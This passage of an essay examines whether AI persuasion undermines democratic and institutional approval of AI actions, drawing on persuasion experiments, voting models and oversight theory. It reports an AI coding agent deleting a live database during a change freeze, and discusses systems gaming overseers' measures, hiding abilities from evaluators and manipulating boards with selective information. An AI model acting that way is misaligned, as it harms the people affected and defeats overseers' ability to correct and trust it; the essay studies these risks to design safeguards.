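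Anthropic denied the suggestion. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had a mixed view of letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

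Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

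The remarks that Mills quotes don't show that Amodei wants AI to govern. Most of them concern particular kinds of decision or possible futures, and the claims about employees come from unnamed sources. But Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is less sharp than he suggests. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps using values derived from humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of government. Lazar and Pascal worry that people could drift into this by letting a capable system first carry out their priorities, then choose the tasks, and eventually set the priorities.

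The idea extends beyond one company. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive giving his own views, calls the expectation that machines will take charge a "silent consensus" in the industry and urges people to reject it. He says people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, the public could end up living under a handover that hardly anyone proposed or approved.

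### Whether a majority can make the transfer permanent

Suppose the companies openly proposed giving a superintelligent system permanent, final authority over laws and resources, and 70 per cent of the world's adults voted for it.

Majorities already make decisions that nobody can undo, such as flooding valleys, letting species die out and burying nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years. If irreversibility alone invalidated a vote, governments could do very little, and refusing the system might be irreversible too, at least for people it would have saved. The transfer differs from these decisions because it would take away later people's power to decide anything, whereas people born after a valley is flooded can still vote on the next dam.

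None of the three grounds for majority rule supports such a transfer. On Christiano's account, the vote gets its authority from people's equal say, which the transfer would end. Pettit's ground would fail because nobody could successfully contest the system's decisions. Landemore's argument doesn't support the transfer either. A majority could be right that the system governs better than people do, but even majorities that are usually right make mistakes, and elections are tolerable partly because the next one can correct them.

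The system might promise to hand power back if people asked, but people would have to remain able to take it back. After thirty years, a parliament could still have the legal right to revoke the system's authority but be unable to use it because nobody else knew how to run the power grid. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Lazar and Pascal draw on automation research suggesting that people who rarely have to intervene tend to do it badly when they must.

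Democratic approval also leaves out people who are not yet born. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that laws and constitutions should expire after that long. Hardly any country has followed him, mainly because later generations can repeal what they inherit. They could not repeal a permanent transfer. If every living person really did consent, they could waive their own claims, but not those of people born in the next century.

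A majority has a much better case for handing over particular decisions for a limited time. Forethought's interim agreement works this way. The vote could be modeled on Sweden's process, in which parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Voters could let a system manage the electricity supply for ten years, keep enough engineers in practice to take over again, and vote again after seeing how the system had done.

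The hardest case is an emergency in which people could survive only by permanently giving up control. A majority might then be right to do it. But because the danger would be the justification, voters would need good evidence of it from someone other than the system that would take control.

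## Whether a group is harder to manipulate than one person

A system that could talk almost any patient into taking a blood thinner might still fail to persuade a hospital's ethics committee, because it would have to win over most of the members. This is one reason to give such decisions to a committee, an agency's board or an electorate. How much a group protects against manipulation depends on whether its members make the same mistakes and on who chooses the information they see.

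### Condorcet's theorem with a persuader

Condorcet's jury theorem, which Landemore uses to defend large electorates, supports trusting a majority over a single voter only if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If each member of a nine-person board is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. The board does better than its members because five or more of them are seldom wrong on the same question.

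Now suppose a persuasive system argues for the wrong answer and convinces each member with probability q. A member votes correctly only if she would have been right anyway and the system fails to convince her, so her accuracy is 0.7(1 − q). A larger board is still better than a smaller one until q reaches about 0.29, where accuracy falls to one half. Above that, adding members makes a wrong majority more likely.

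The system might instead sway all the members at once, for example with one misleading report that the whole board relies on. With probability q this makes the board wrong, and otherwise the board performs as usual, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − q however many members it has. This is a correlated failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same ability or source of information.

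| Chance that the majority is right | 1 member | 9 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuader | 70% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| q = 0.2, members turned separately | 56% | 64% | 89% |
| q = 0.2, members turned together | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| q = 0.4, members turned separately | 42% | 31% | 5% |
| q = 0.4, members turned together | 42% | 54% | 60% |

Correlated failure is sometimes less harmful than independent failure. When q is 0.4, the board does better if the system turns everyone together, because 60 per cent of the time it turns nobody and the majority vote works normally. Neither kind of board is reliable when q is 0.95. The board is right at most 5 per cent of the time if the system turns everyone together, and almost never if it turns members separately.

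These figures are for a system that always argues for the wrong answer. A system that argued for the right one would make the board more accurate, but the members would have to know which kind they were dealing with.

### Requiring more than a majority

A board can make approval harder by requiring more votes. The next table uses the same nine members and sets q at 0.4 for a system that argues for a harmful proposal. The last column shows how often the board would approve a good proposal if nobody tried to influence the board.

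| Votes needed to approve | Harmful proposal passes, members turned separately | Harmful proposal passes, members turned together | Good proposal passes, no persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 69% | 46% | 90% |
| 7 of 9 | 20% | 40% | 46% |
| 9 of 9 | under 1% | 40% | 4% |

Requiring a unanimous vote stops almost every harmful proposal if the system has to persuade each member separately, but it also stops 96 per cent of the good ones. It does little against an argument that persuades everyone, because no member will object. Real boards would approve more good proposals, since members discuss a case and correct some of one another's mistakes, but discussion also makes their votes less independent.

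### Winning a vote with true information

So far the persuader has won by getting people to believe something false, but *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a persuader can also win by telling voters only the truth. In the paper's model, a politician who wants a proposal to pass designs the investigation that voters will rely on. She can't lie about the results, and the voters interpret them perfectly.

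The first example has three voters, A, B and C, and three equally likely states of the world. We can picture the voters as three towns voting on a shared hospital before anyone knows which town will get it. The town that gets the hospital gains 1.1, and each of the other two loses 1 because it pays towards a hospital that is too far away. If the proposal is rejected, every town gets zero. With no further information, each town expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.3, from the proposal, so all three vote no. If they learned the site, the two losing towns would vote the proposal down.

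The politician therefore commissions a survey that names one of the two towns where the hospital won't go, chosen with equal probability. Suppose it rules out C. A and B now each have an even chance of getting the hospital, so each expects (1.1 − 1)/2, or +0.05, and votes yes. The proposal passes by two votes to one, as it would whichever town the survey ruled out. At the outset, each town can therefore expect to lose 0.3 and would be better off without the survey, even though the survey is truthful and everyone votes in their own interest.

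If A decides for everyone and the payoffs stay the same, the politician's best survey comes out favourable whenever the site is A, and 55 per cent of the time when it isn't. After a favourable result, A has about a 48 per cent chance of getting the hospital. A's possible gain then exactly balances its possible loss, and Alonso and Câmara assume that a voter in this position says yes. The survey comes out favourable 70 per cent of the time (1/3 + 0.55 × 2/3), so one voter is harder to win over than a majority of three. A breaks even on average, but B and C each expect to lose about 0.32, slightly more than they would under majority rule.

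Under a unanimity rule, the proposal never passes. The three towns' payoffs add up to −0.9 wherever the hospital goes, so if all three have the same information, at least one always expects to lose and vetoes the proposal.

Suppose the winning town gains 5 instead of 1.1. If the towns know nothing about the site, each expects to gain (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1, so the proposal passes even under unanimity. If they learn the site first, the two losers veto it, and all three towns miss a gamble that each wanted to take. Majority rule also fails in this case, because the losers outnumber the winner, but unanimity fails with less information, because ruling out one town as the winner is enough to produce a veto. Unanimity therefore protects voters from a persuader who wants approval, but it also lets anyone block a good proposal by publishing the facts.

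This is a small version of Hansson's society of vetoes. The towns could avoid this by agreeing that the winner will pay each loser 1.5, which leaves all three ahead. That isn't possible when the winner gains only 1.1, because there is no surplus to share. Hansson pointed out that even with a surplus, each loser might hold out for more.

Alonso and Câmara also prove more generally that, under unanimity, a politician who wants approval can't make any voter worse off on average by choosing what to investigate. Under simple majority rule, at least half the voters never gain from her investigation, and sometimes they lose. This can happen even when all the voters would agree if they had full information. She gives them partial information that makes them disagree, then uses the disagreement to assemble a majority. A board of nine that needs five votes has 126 possible groups of five, and she has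 to satisfy only one of them.

According to Alonso and Câmara's *On-Line Appendix*, persuading a group of voters is exactly as hard as persuading one suitably chosen person if all the voters rank the possible states from best to worst in the same order. Requiring more votes means the equivalent person is one who is harder to persuade. On this analysis, a group's resistance comes from its voting rule and its members' preferences, and adding members does not by itself make it harder to manipulate.

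Voters might try to protect themselves by promising to reject any proposal unless the politician reveals everything. Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters would keep this promise, because most of them will want to approve once a partial report favours approval. The promise would also be harder to enforce than a fixed voting rule, since it would be hard to prove in court that the report was incomplete.

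In the model, the politician controls all the evidence and the voters have no information of their own. Few real persuaders have that much control, but a system that chose which tests to run and wrote a board's only briefing could come close. The board could check every sentence in the briefing and find nothing false.

### How well AI persuades individuals

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted final ratings by 11.8 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants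 still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

Personalizing arguments to the individual made the models only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better. If one generic argument persuades most people, a system doesn't need to study each board member, and the members are more likely to make the same mistake.

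Training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a much larger commercial model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers estimated that combining every method could shift opinion by 16 points on average and by 26 among people who initially disagreed, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

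Vargiu and Nai also describe experiments by Lin and colleagues on real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a larger shift of 3.9 points when a pro-Harris model talked to likely Trump voters. *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that the 2,306 participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment.

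These effects are much smaller than those Hackenburg and colleagues found, probably because most Americans already had firm views about Trump and Harris. When Lin's team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. A regulator's board is more like the ballot measure case, since it often has to judge a proposal its members haven't seen before, although they know much more about the general subject than most voters do.

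Other studies compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots asked to argue for immigration never refused, and they persuaded people more than a short video of a human advocate did. The chatbots had some advantage because, unlike the video, they could answer questions. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments in which chatbots were about as persuasive as traditional methods and cost an estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100. Traditional methods still reached more people, because someone has to get voters to talk to a chatbot first.

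### AI against expert persuaders

A board might rely on skilled human advocates to answer a persuasive AI system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The study recruited ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

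| Human persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't significantly improve their results. None of the 275 individuals in the main comparison did better than the AI's average.

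The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims participants heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

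When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. However, no one in the study had to make a binding decision before these effects faded.

Persuasion can also change what people do. In a separate test, the AI persuaded participants to give Save the Children an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that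 produced the most signatures. The increase in signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause, so a persuader might win a vote without converting any opponents, by getting hesitant supporters to act.

None of these results gives a value for q, though one comes fairly close. In the debating study, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, against 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. If a system could turn 48 per cent of a board's members separately, q would be well above 0.29, the point at which a larger board stops helping. But some of those people had only mild objections, and some might have changed their minds anyway. The issues were also political questions with no agreed right answer, and nobody argued the other side.

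### Groups, officials and juries

Nearly all this evidence concerns members of the public who talked to an AI alone. Experiments on whether AI can persuade officials, expert committees or juries appear to be rare, and regulators have little reason to volunteer for one. The closest is a 2020 field experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. The legislators answered the AI's emails almost as often as the students', but the experiment didn't measure whether any legislator changed position.

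Expertise might protect a board only in some ways. In the debating study, the AI's lead was modestly smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew little (7.0 points). Officials also have staff, legal duties and a reason to be careful. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. An agency that had taken good advice from a system for ten years would be dealing with something more like a colleague than a stranger.

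Experiments on groups have mostly tested AI as a helper. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups tried to choose the best city for a sporting event. The task was a "hidden profile", in which each member has different facts and the group can find the best answer only by combining them. Some groups worked alone, and others received a written reminder, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. The AI facilitator got quiet members to contribute and groups to share more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final decision.

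*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar test with 92 groups of three. An AI that addressed the whole group was best at bringing out the facts that favoured the right candidate. An AI that helped members individually brought out fewer of these facts, but when at least one member had enough information to see the answer, nearly all its groups chose correctly. A board can therefore fail at sharing facts or at acting on them, which are partly separate problems.

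Groups also put pressure on their members to agree. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents repeatedly described things to one another and gradually settled on shared expressions. People resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, but stopped resisting once the agents' wording had become close to the group's norm. The stakes were low compared with a decision such as approving a drug. Still, a system that can't persuade a sceptical board member directly might succeed by first persuading her colleagues.

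### Fabricated public comments

Regulators often invite the public to comment before they make a rule. A persuader can use this process to influence a whole board at once, because every member sees the same apparent public opinion.

In 2017, before modern chatbots existed, the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general found that 18 million of them were fake (Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted about 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million (Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*). Three marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but investigators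 found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud (Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*).

In a later case, mass comments may have affected a closer decision. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board considered rules that would put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff estimated the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board usually receives only a handful of comments on an item, but this time it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote.

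Nobody has shown how many of the comments were fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the people named on them and received five replies, two from people who had sent the comments and three from people who knew nothing about them. One email thanked the agency's chief for opposing a rule that his agency had written. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign. The board also had other reasons to vote no, since almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The rules would also have failed on a 6–6 tie, so the emails would have had to change two votes to reverse the result.

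Even the count of comments can be false. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the American government's main rulemaking website could say how many people it represented. Marcum and Haddad tested this, and one proposal's count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grants, but the true figure was about 164,000. Officials have since removed the question from the form.

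American law already gives agencies a partial defence. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the law requires agencies to consider the substance of the arguments they receive, but not the number of comments. An agency that followed this strictly could ignore 20,000 copies of one letter, but elected board members will probably still notice the number. A capable AI system could also write 20,000 letters that each made a different argument, and the agency's staff would struggle to read them without an AI to summarize them.

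A California Senate committee analysis warned that AI-generated comments could drown out the real public. In September 2026 the state enacted a law that excludes AI systems from the "persons" who have rights under its public meetings and public records acts, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). An older California law bans bots that hide their artificial identity, but it covers only sales and election votes, according to a California Assembly analysis. The new law doesn't help officials tell whether the person named on a letter wrote it or even knows about it, so agencies also need to check identities. The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for this.

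### Opposing advocates

Courts protect juries partly by letting each side answer the other. The hospital example shows why this can work. After the survey rules out C, an opponent who knows the site can announce it, and the losing town will change its vote, ending the politician's majority. But opposing advocates can also cause paralysis. In the version where the winner gains 5, the same opponent would block a proposal that every town wanted at the outset.

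The opponent has to know the relevant facts, and a company or system that controls all the data can prevent that. A board could require the applicant to give both advocates the same data and pay for the opponent to run its own tests. This would also reduce the dependence that leads to regulatory capture.

The opponent must also be persuasive enough to matter. World-class debaters lost to the AI when each side talked to people separately, and they might do no better in a direct debate. A board could give the opponent an AI system as well, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a developer can bias a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. Two copies of one model may also share blind spots. Giving the opponent a different developer's model would be safer, if that model is nearly as capable.

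A good human opponent might still succeed by pointing out one decisive error, because checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. This works better on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a trial counted all its heart attacks, than on value judgments, such as how many heart attacks are worth accepting for pain relief.

### Separate information

Members who consult different experts and read different studies are less likely to make the same mistake. Using different sources is the most direct way to preserve the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. It fails if all the experts rely on the same AI system, or if that system wrote the studies, because the board then has a single source even though it appears to have several.

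Members also have to compare what they learned. Suppose the politician in the hospital example sends each town a private report that is always favourable if the hospital would go to that town, and favourable 55 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. She also makes sure that the two losing towns' reports always match. Each town that receives a favourable report is just willing to vote yes. All three therefore approve the proposal 55 per cent of the time, even under the unanimity rule, which no public information could defeat.

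The towns could stop this by showing one another their reports. They would learn nothing about the site from three favourable reports, so each would again expect to lose 0.3 and vote no. A town that understood the scheme could also reach this conclusion alone, because its vote decides the result only when the other two towns have voted yes. But few people reason this way about a private conversation. A board that lets a system brief its members one at a time should keep a record of each conversation and let every member read it.

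Alsobay's experiment suggests that encouraging people to share isn't enough. A better procedure might have each member write down her judgement and evidence before the meeting, so the group has several independent opinions before anyone hears the most confident one. The members could then discuss the differences.

Some boards may want an AI to run the discussion or draft a statement everyone can accept. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers this promising but does not settle how to protect the mediator from tampering or what happens if participants misstate their views. A mediator that summarizes each member's opinion for the others is another shared source, and a small bias in its summaries would reach every member at once.

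### Secret ballots, waiting and length limits

A secret ballot protects a member who disagrees with the group but doesn't want to say so. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately or when one actor gave the right answer. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tests a similar situation, in which an AI tries to persuade a person while a second AI plays another listener. The person is more likely to go along if the second AI appears convinced. A board should therefore keep AI participants from announcing opinions before its members vote.

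Secret voting doesn't help a member whom the system has already persuaded. It also makes it harder for the public to hold members responsible or notice if one always sides with the applicant. A board could first vote secretly to find out how much its members really disagree, then vote publicly with written reasons.

Waiting probably also helps. In the 2025 experiments, about 60 per cent of the effect had gone after a month, so a board that heard the system's case in March and voted in April might be noticeably less influenced. But the participants in those experiments didn't go back to the arguments. Board members would reread their notes, and a system with continued access could persuade them again. A waiting period therefore needs a rule against further contact with the system, and members should spend the time hearing from other people.

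Limits on speed and length have the most direct experimental support. Under these limits, the AI lost its whole advantage over coached debaters but still changed as many minds as they did. Courts already set page limits for written arguments, and a board could limit an applicant's submissions and require a day between questions and answers. The board would lose some useful information, since an honest system would also have less room to explain itself. Labels are less effective, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that an AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive.

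All the measured limits apply to present systems, which persuade largely by supplying many claims quickly. A more capable system might need only one short argument, which a page limit wouldn't stop.

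## Whether authorization only moves the problem up a level

If a city doubted that its water board could resist a persuasive system, it might ask a court or a legislature to review the board's decisions. But the system could try to persuade the judges or legislators too. According to the regress argument, whatever undermines a person's consent also undermines the body that replaces it, and every body above that one.

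### The regress argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A body's approval licenses an act only if the body judges independently of the party seeking approval.
2. A persuasive enough system can undermine that independence in any human it influences.
3. Institutions judge through such humans.
4. The same holds of any further body that vouches for the institution.
5. So no body at any level can restore the licence that the individual's consent failed to give.

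Computer science has a similar problem. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) discusses an infinite regress of verifiers. A program that checks mathematical proofs may contain mistakes, so something has to check it, and something else has to check that. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that using one AGI to supervise another repeats the difficulty, because the supervisor needs supervising too. It relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. People can still check many programs, so the theorem doesn't show that every chain of supervisors fails in practice.

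The argument about persuasion depends on facts about people, not on a theorem. It also concerns only what the system can do, and the example of the friend who recommends a dentist suggested that such an ability doesn't void an agreement by itself. But if the board's approval still counts for that reason, so does the patient's consent, and the board was unnecessary. A defender of institutions therefore has to find something that a board has and a patient lacks.

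### Whether approval needs independent judgement

Some accounts of legitimate authority don't mention independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which an authority is legitimate because of its results, because it acts on principles its subjects agree to, or because it treats citizens as equals when it makes law.

If fairness is enough, a procedure might license an act without anyone judging the act itself. A clinic with too few appointments could draw lots, and the patients who lost couldn't complain of unfairness. But lotteries suit sharing out a benefit, and a coin toss would be a foolish way for a city to decide whether to change its water. When a decision calls for judgement, fairness again requires independence. A system that had formed everyone's aims would in effect cast every vote, which would violate Christiano's requirement that citizens form their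 own aims.

If good results are enough to justify an act, a board's approval adds nothing to the justification. The board could approve whatever a wise and well-meaning system proposed and might still have an excellent record. Someone would also have to judge whether the results were good, and people who understand far less than the system does may be unable to do that.

### Rost's six dimensions

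In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether people could legitimately give a superintelligent system a limited role in government, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. The system would have a fixed mandate, and existing governments would keep all their other powers. People could suspend or dissolve the role, which would lapse unless they renewed it. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job. He judges the arrangement on six dimensions and considers it inadequate if it fails on any one of them.

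| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's existing example | Problem with a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons that citizens can assess | A sentencing algorithm that Wisconsin judges may consult but not let decide | Citizens can't follow its reasoning |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to questions, and penalties | Central banks | Overseers can't evaluate its work |
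| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, with a six-month limit | It could get round the controls |
| Non-domination | People can effectively challenge it | The European Commission | People have a right to override it but may lack the ability |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions stay at the lowest level that works | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its mandate keeps growing because it does everything better |
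| Institutional resilience | One failure doesn't bring down the rest | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system |

By contrast, politicians let central banks control monetary policy partly because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. Legislators usually know less about monetary policy than the bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor with help from their own economists, and appoint someone else. These checks work separately, so a bank that reveals little about its reasoning may still have to answer to a committee, and a governor who answers badly may lose the job.

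Rost argues that the checks would fail together under a superintelligent authority. Overseers couldn't understand the published records, tell a good answer from a bad one in testimony, or know when to impose a penalty. Each check needs what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity of understanding between those who govern and the people they govern. Legitimacy and non-domination need it too, so Rost expects these seemingly separate safeguards to fail along with accountability.

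Rost regards good results as the strongest argument for government by AI, but doubts that people could judge them. The system might change so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict and influence the measures people used. For example, a city might judge its health system by hospital admissions and not notice that the system had discouraged sick people from seeking care. Overseers need good measures to judge results, but they lack the abilities needed to tell whether the measures are good.

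This is convincing for a broad aim such as a just economy, but less so for an effect that a simple instrument can detect. In a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being as capable as the people they inspect. Rost thinks AI capabilities have no equivalent, because a test can reveal an ability but can't prove that a model lacks one. But an approving board often has to judge a particular act, and many acts leave physical traces.

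Rost doesn't think all six problems are permanent. Technical progress might make the system more accountable and easier to correct. Independent courts could enforce the limits of its mandate, and several systems could check one another, so that less depended on any one of them. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder problems. Better tools would help if people lack only the means to see the system's reasoning, but if they couldn't follow it even with full access, Rost thinks political theory would need new ideas.

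### Whether Rost's result is built in

Rost takes his tests from theories that require citizens to understand and challenge those who govern them, so a system that nobody can understand seems bound to fail them, whatever its other qualities. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the tests. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, for instance, while the sentencing algorithm partly fails on legitimacy. These results show that the tests can be used to distinguish between human institutions. But people can understand all of those institutions well enough to oversee them, so the results don't show that an incomprehensible system could ever pass.

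His other reply is better. He admits the theories' commitments and asks, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the proposed system or with the theory. He also says that a more permissive theory would have to base legitimacy on something like outcomes alone, find limits that prevent arbitrary interference however capable the system is, and show how to stop the checks from failing together.

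Rost's system holds governing authority, whereas the regress argument concerns a system that has to ask permission. Applying his analysis to a board that approves an AI's proposals therefore extends it to a different case. A governing system stays in charge if its overseers do nothing, but a system that needs a board's approval may not act until the board gives it. Even a confused board can protect people by withholding approval, though they then lose the benefits of good proposals. The difference shrinks if the board has approved the last 500 proposals without understanding them, because it then has authority only in name.

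Rost takes part of this step in his companion paper, where he rates six arrangements for overseeing AI, one of them an analogy with nuclear inspection. He rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices weak on one dimension, the UK's AI Security Institute weak on four, and AI companies' voluntary commitments weak on all six. These ratings fit the view that oversight weakens as systems become more capable, but Rost did them all alone, and he points out that the most capable systems also have the youngest and weakest institutions. The British institute gets its worst rating, on correction, because it has no legal power to block a model, and Parliament could grant it that power however capable the models are.

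### Deciding before the system can argue

The system can only undermine the judgement of people it influences. It could not have influenced a legislature that set a rule ten years before the system existed, and it may have little influence on people who never deal with it and get none of their information from it. Approval might therefore be independent if it comes before the system can influence it, or from people who have little enough contact with the system.

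The FDA already approves some changes to medical devices this way. In a predetermined change control plan, a company lists the changes it may make to an adaptive device and the conditions that would trigger a new review. The company then doesn't need to justify each listed change again when it makes it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes something similar for AI systems that defend computer networks. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", which lists what the system may do at machine speed. Everything in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate. For example, the system might isolate an infected computer immediately, but it would need approval before doing anything it couldn't undo. If there was no time to wait for approval, it couldn't take that action.

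Ghanem supports the focus on reversibility with a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The instruction to change nothing didn't stop the agent, but people recovered the data from a stored copy.

An early rule has the weaknesses of any fixed test or list. Its makers may not foresee the case, and the system can argue about what the rule covers or look for harmful proposals that satisfy it. Rost thinks change plans stop working once a system can game their limits. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a word such as "safe". The legislature must also make the rule slow to amend, or the system could persuade current legislators to change it.

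### What procedures can do that their members can't

An institution can be harder to persuade than any of its members. A thief might persuade every clerk in a bank to open the vault at midnight, but if the vault has a time lock, none of them can. Similarly, a laboratory technician who wants to help an applicant can't easily do so if the samples arrive without names.

Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it meets its specification. The proof doesn't depend on whether an inspector found the developers convincing. But it shows only that the software does what the specification requires. People chose the specification, and someone could have persuaded them to choose a bad one.

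*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of what an evaluator can establish by testing an AI system. It starts from the premise that nobody can judge a difference they can't perceive. If an inspector sees two shades of green as identical, a system that can tell them apart can answer as though it couldn't, without the inspector knowing. Mahran proves that a system at least as discerning as its evaluator can pass for the evaluator's equal, while a system that misses distinctions the evaluator can see will fail if the evaluator tests enough cases. A pass therefore shows that the system can draw certain distinctions, but doesn't rule out that it can draw others.

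Asking harder questions doesn't solve this, because the same evaluator still grades the answers. A better evaluator would help, but an even better one would have to judge how good it was, and so on.

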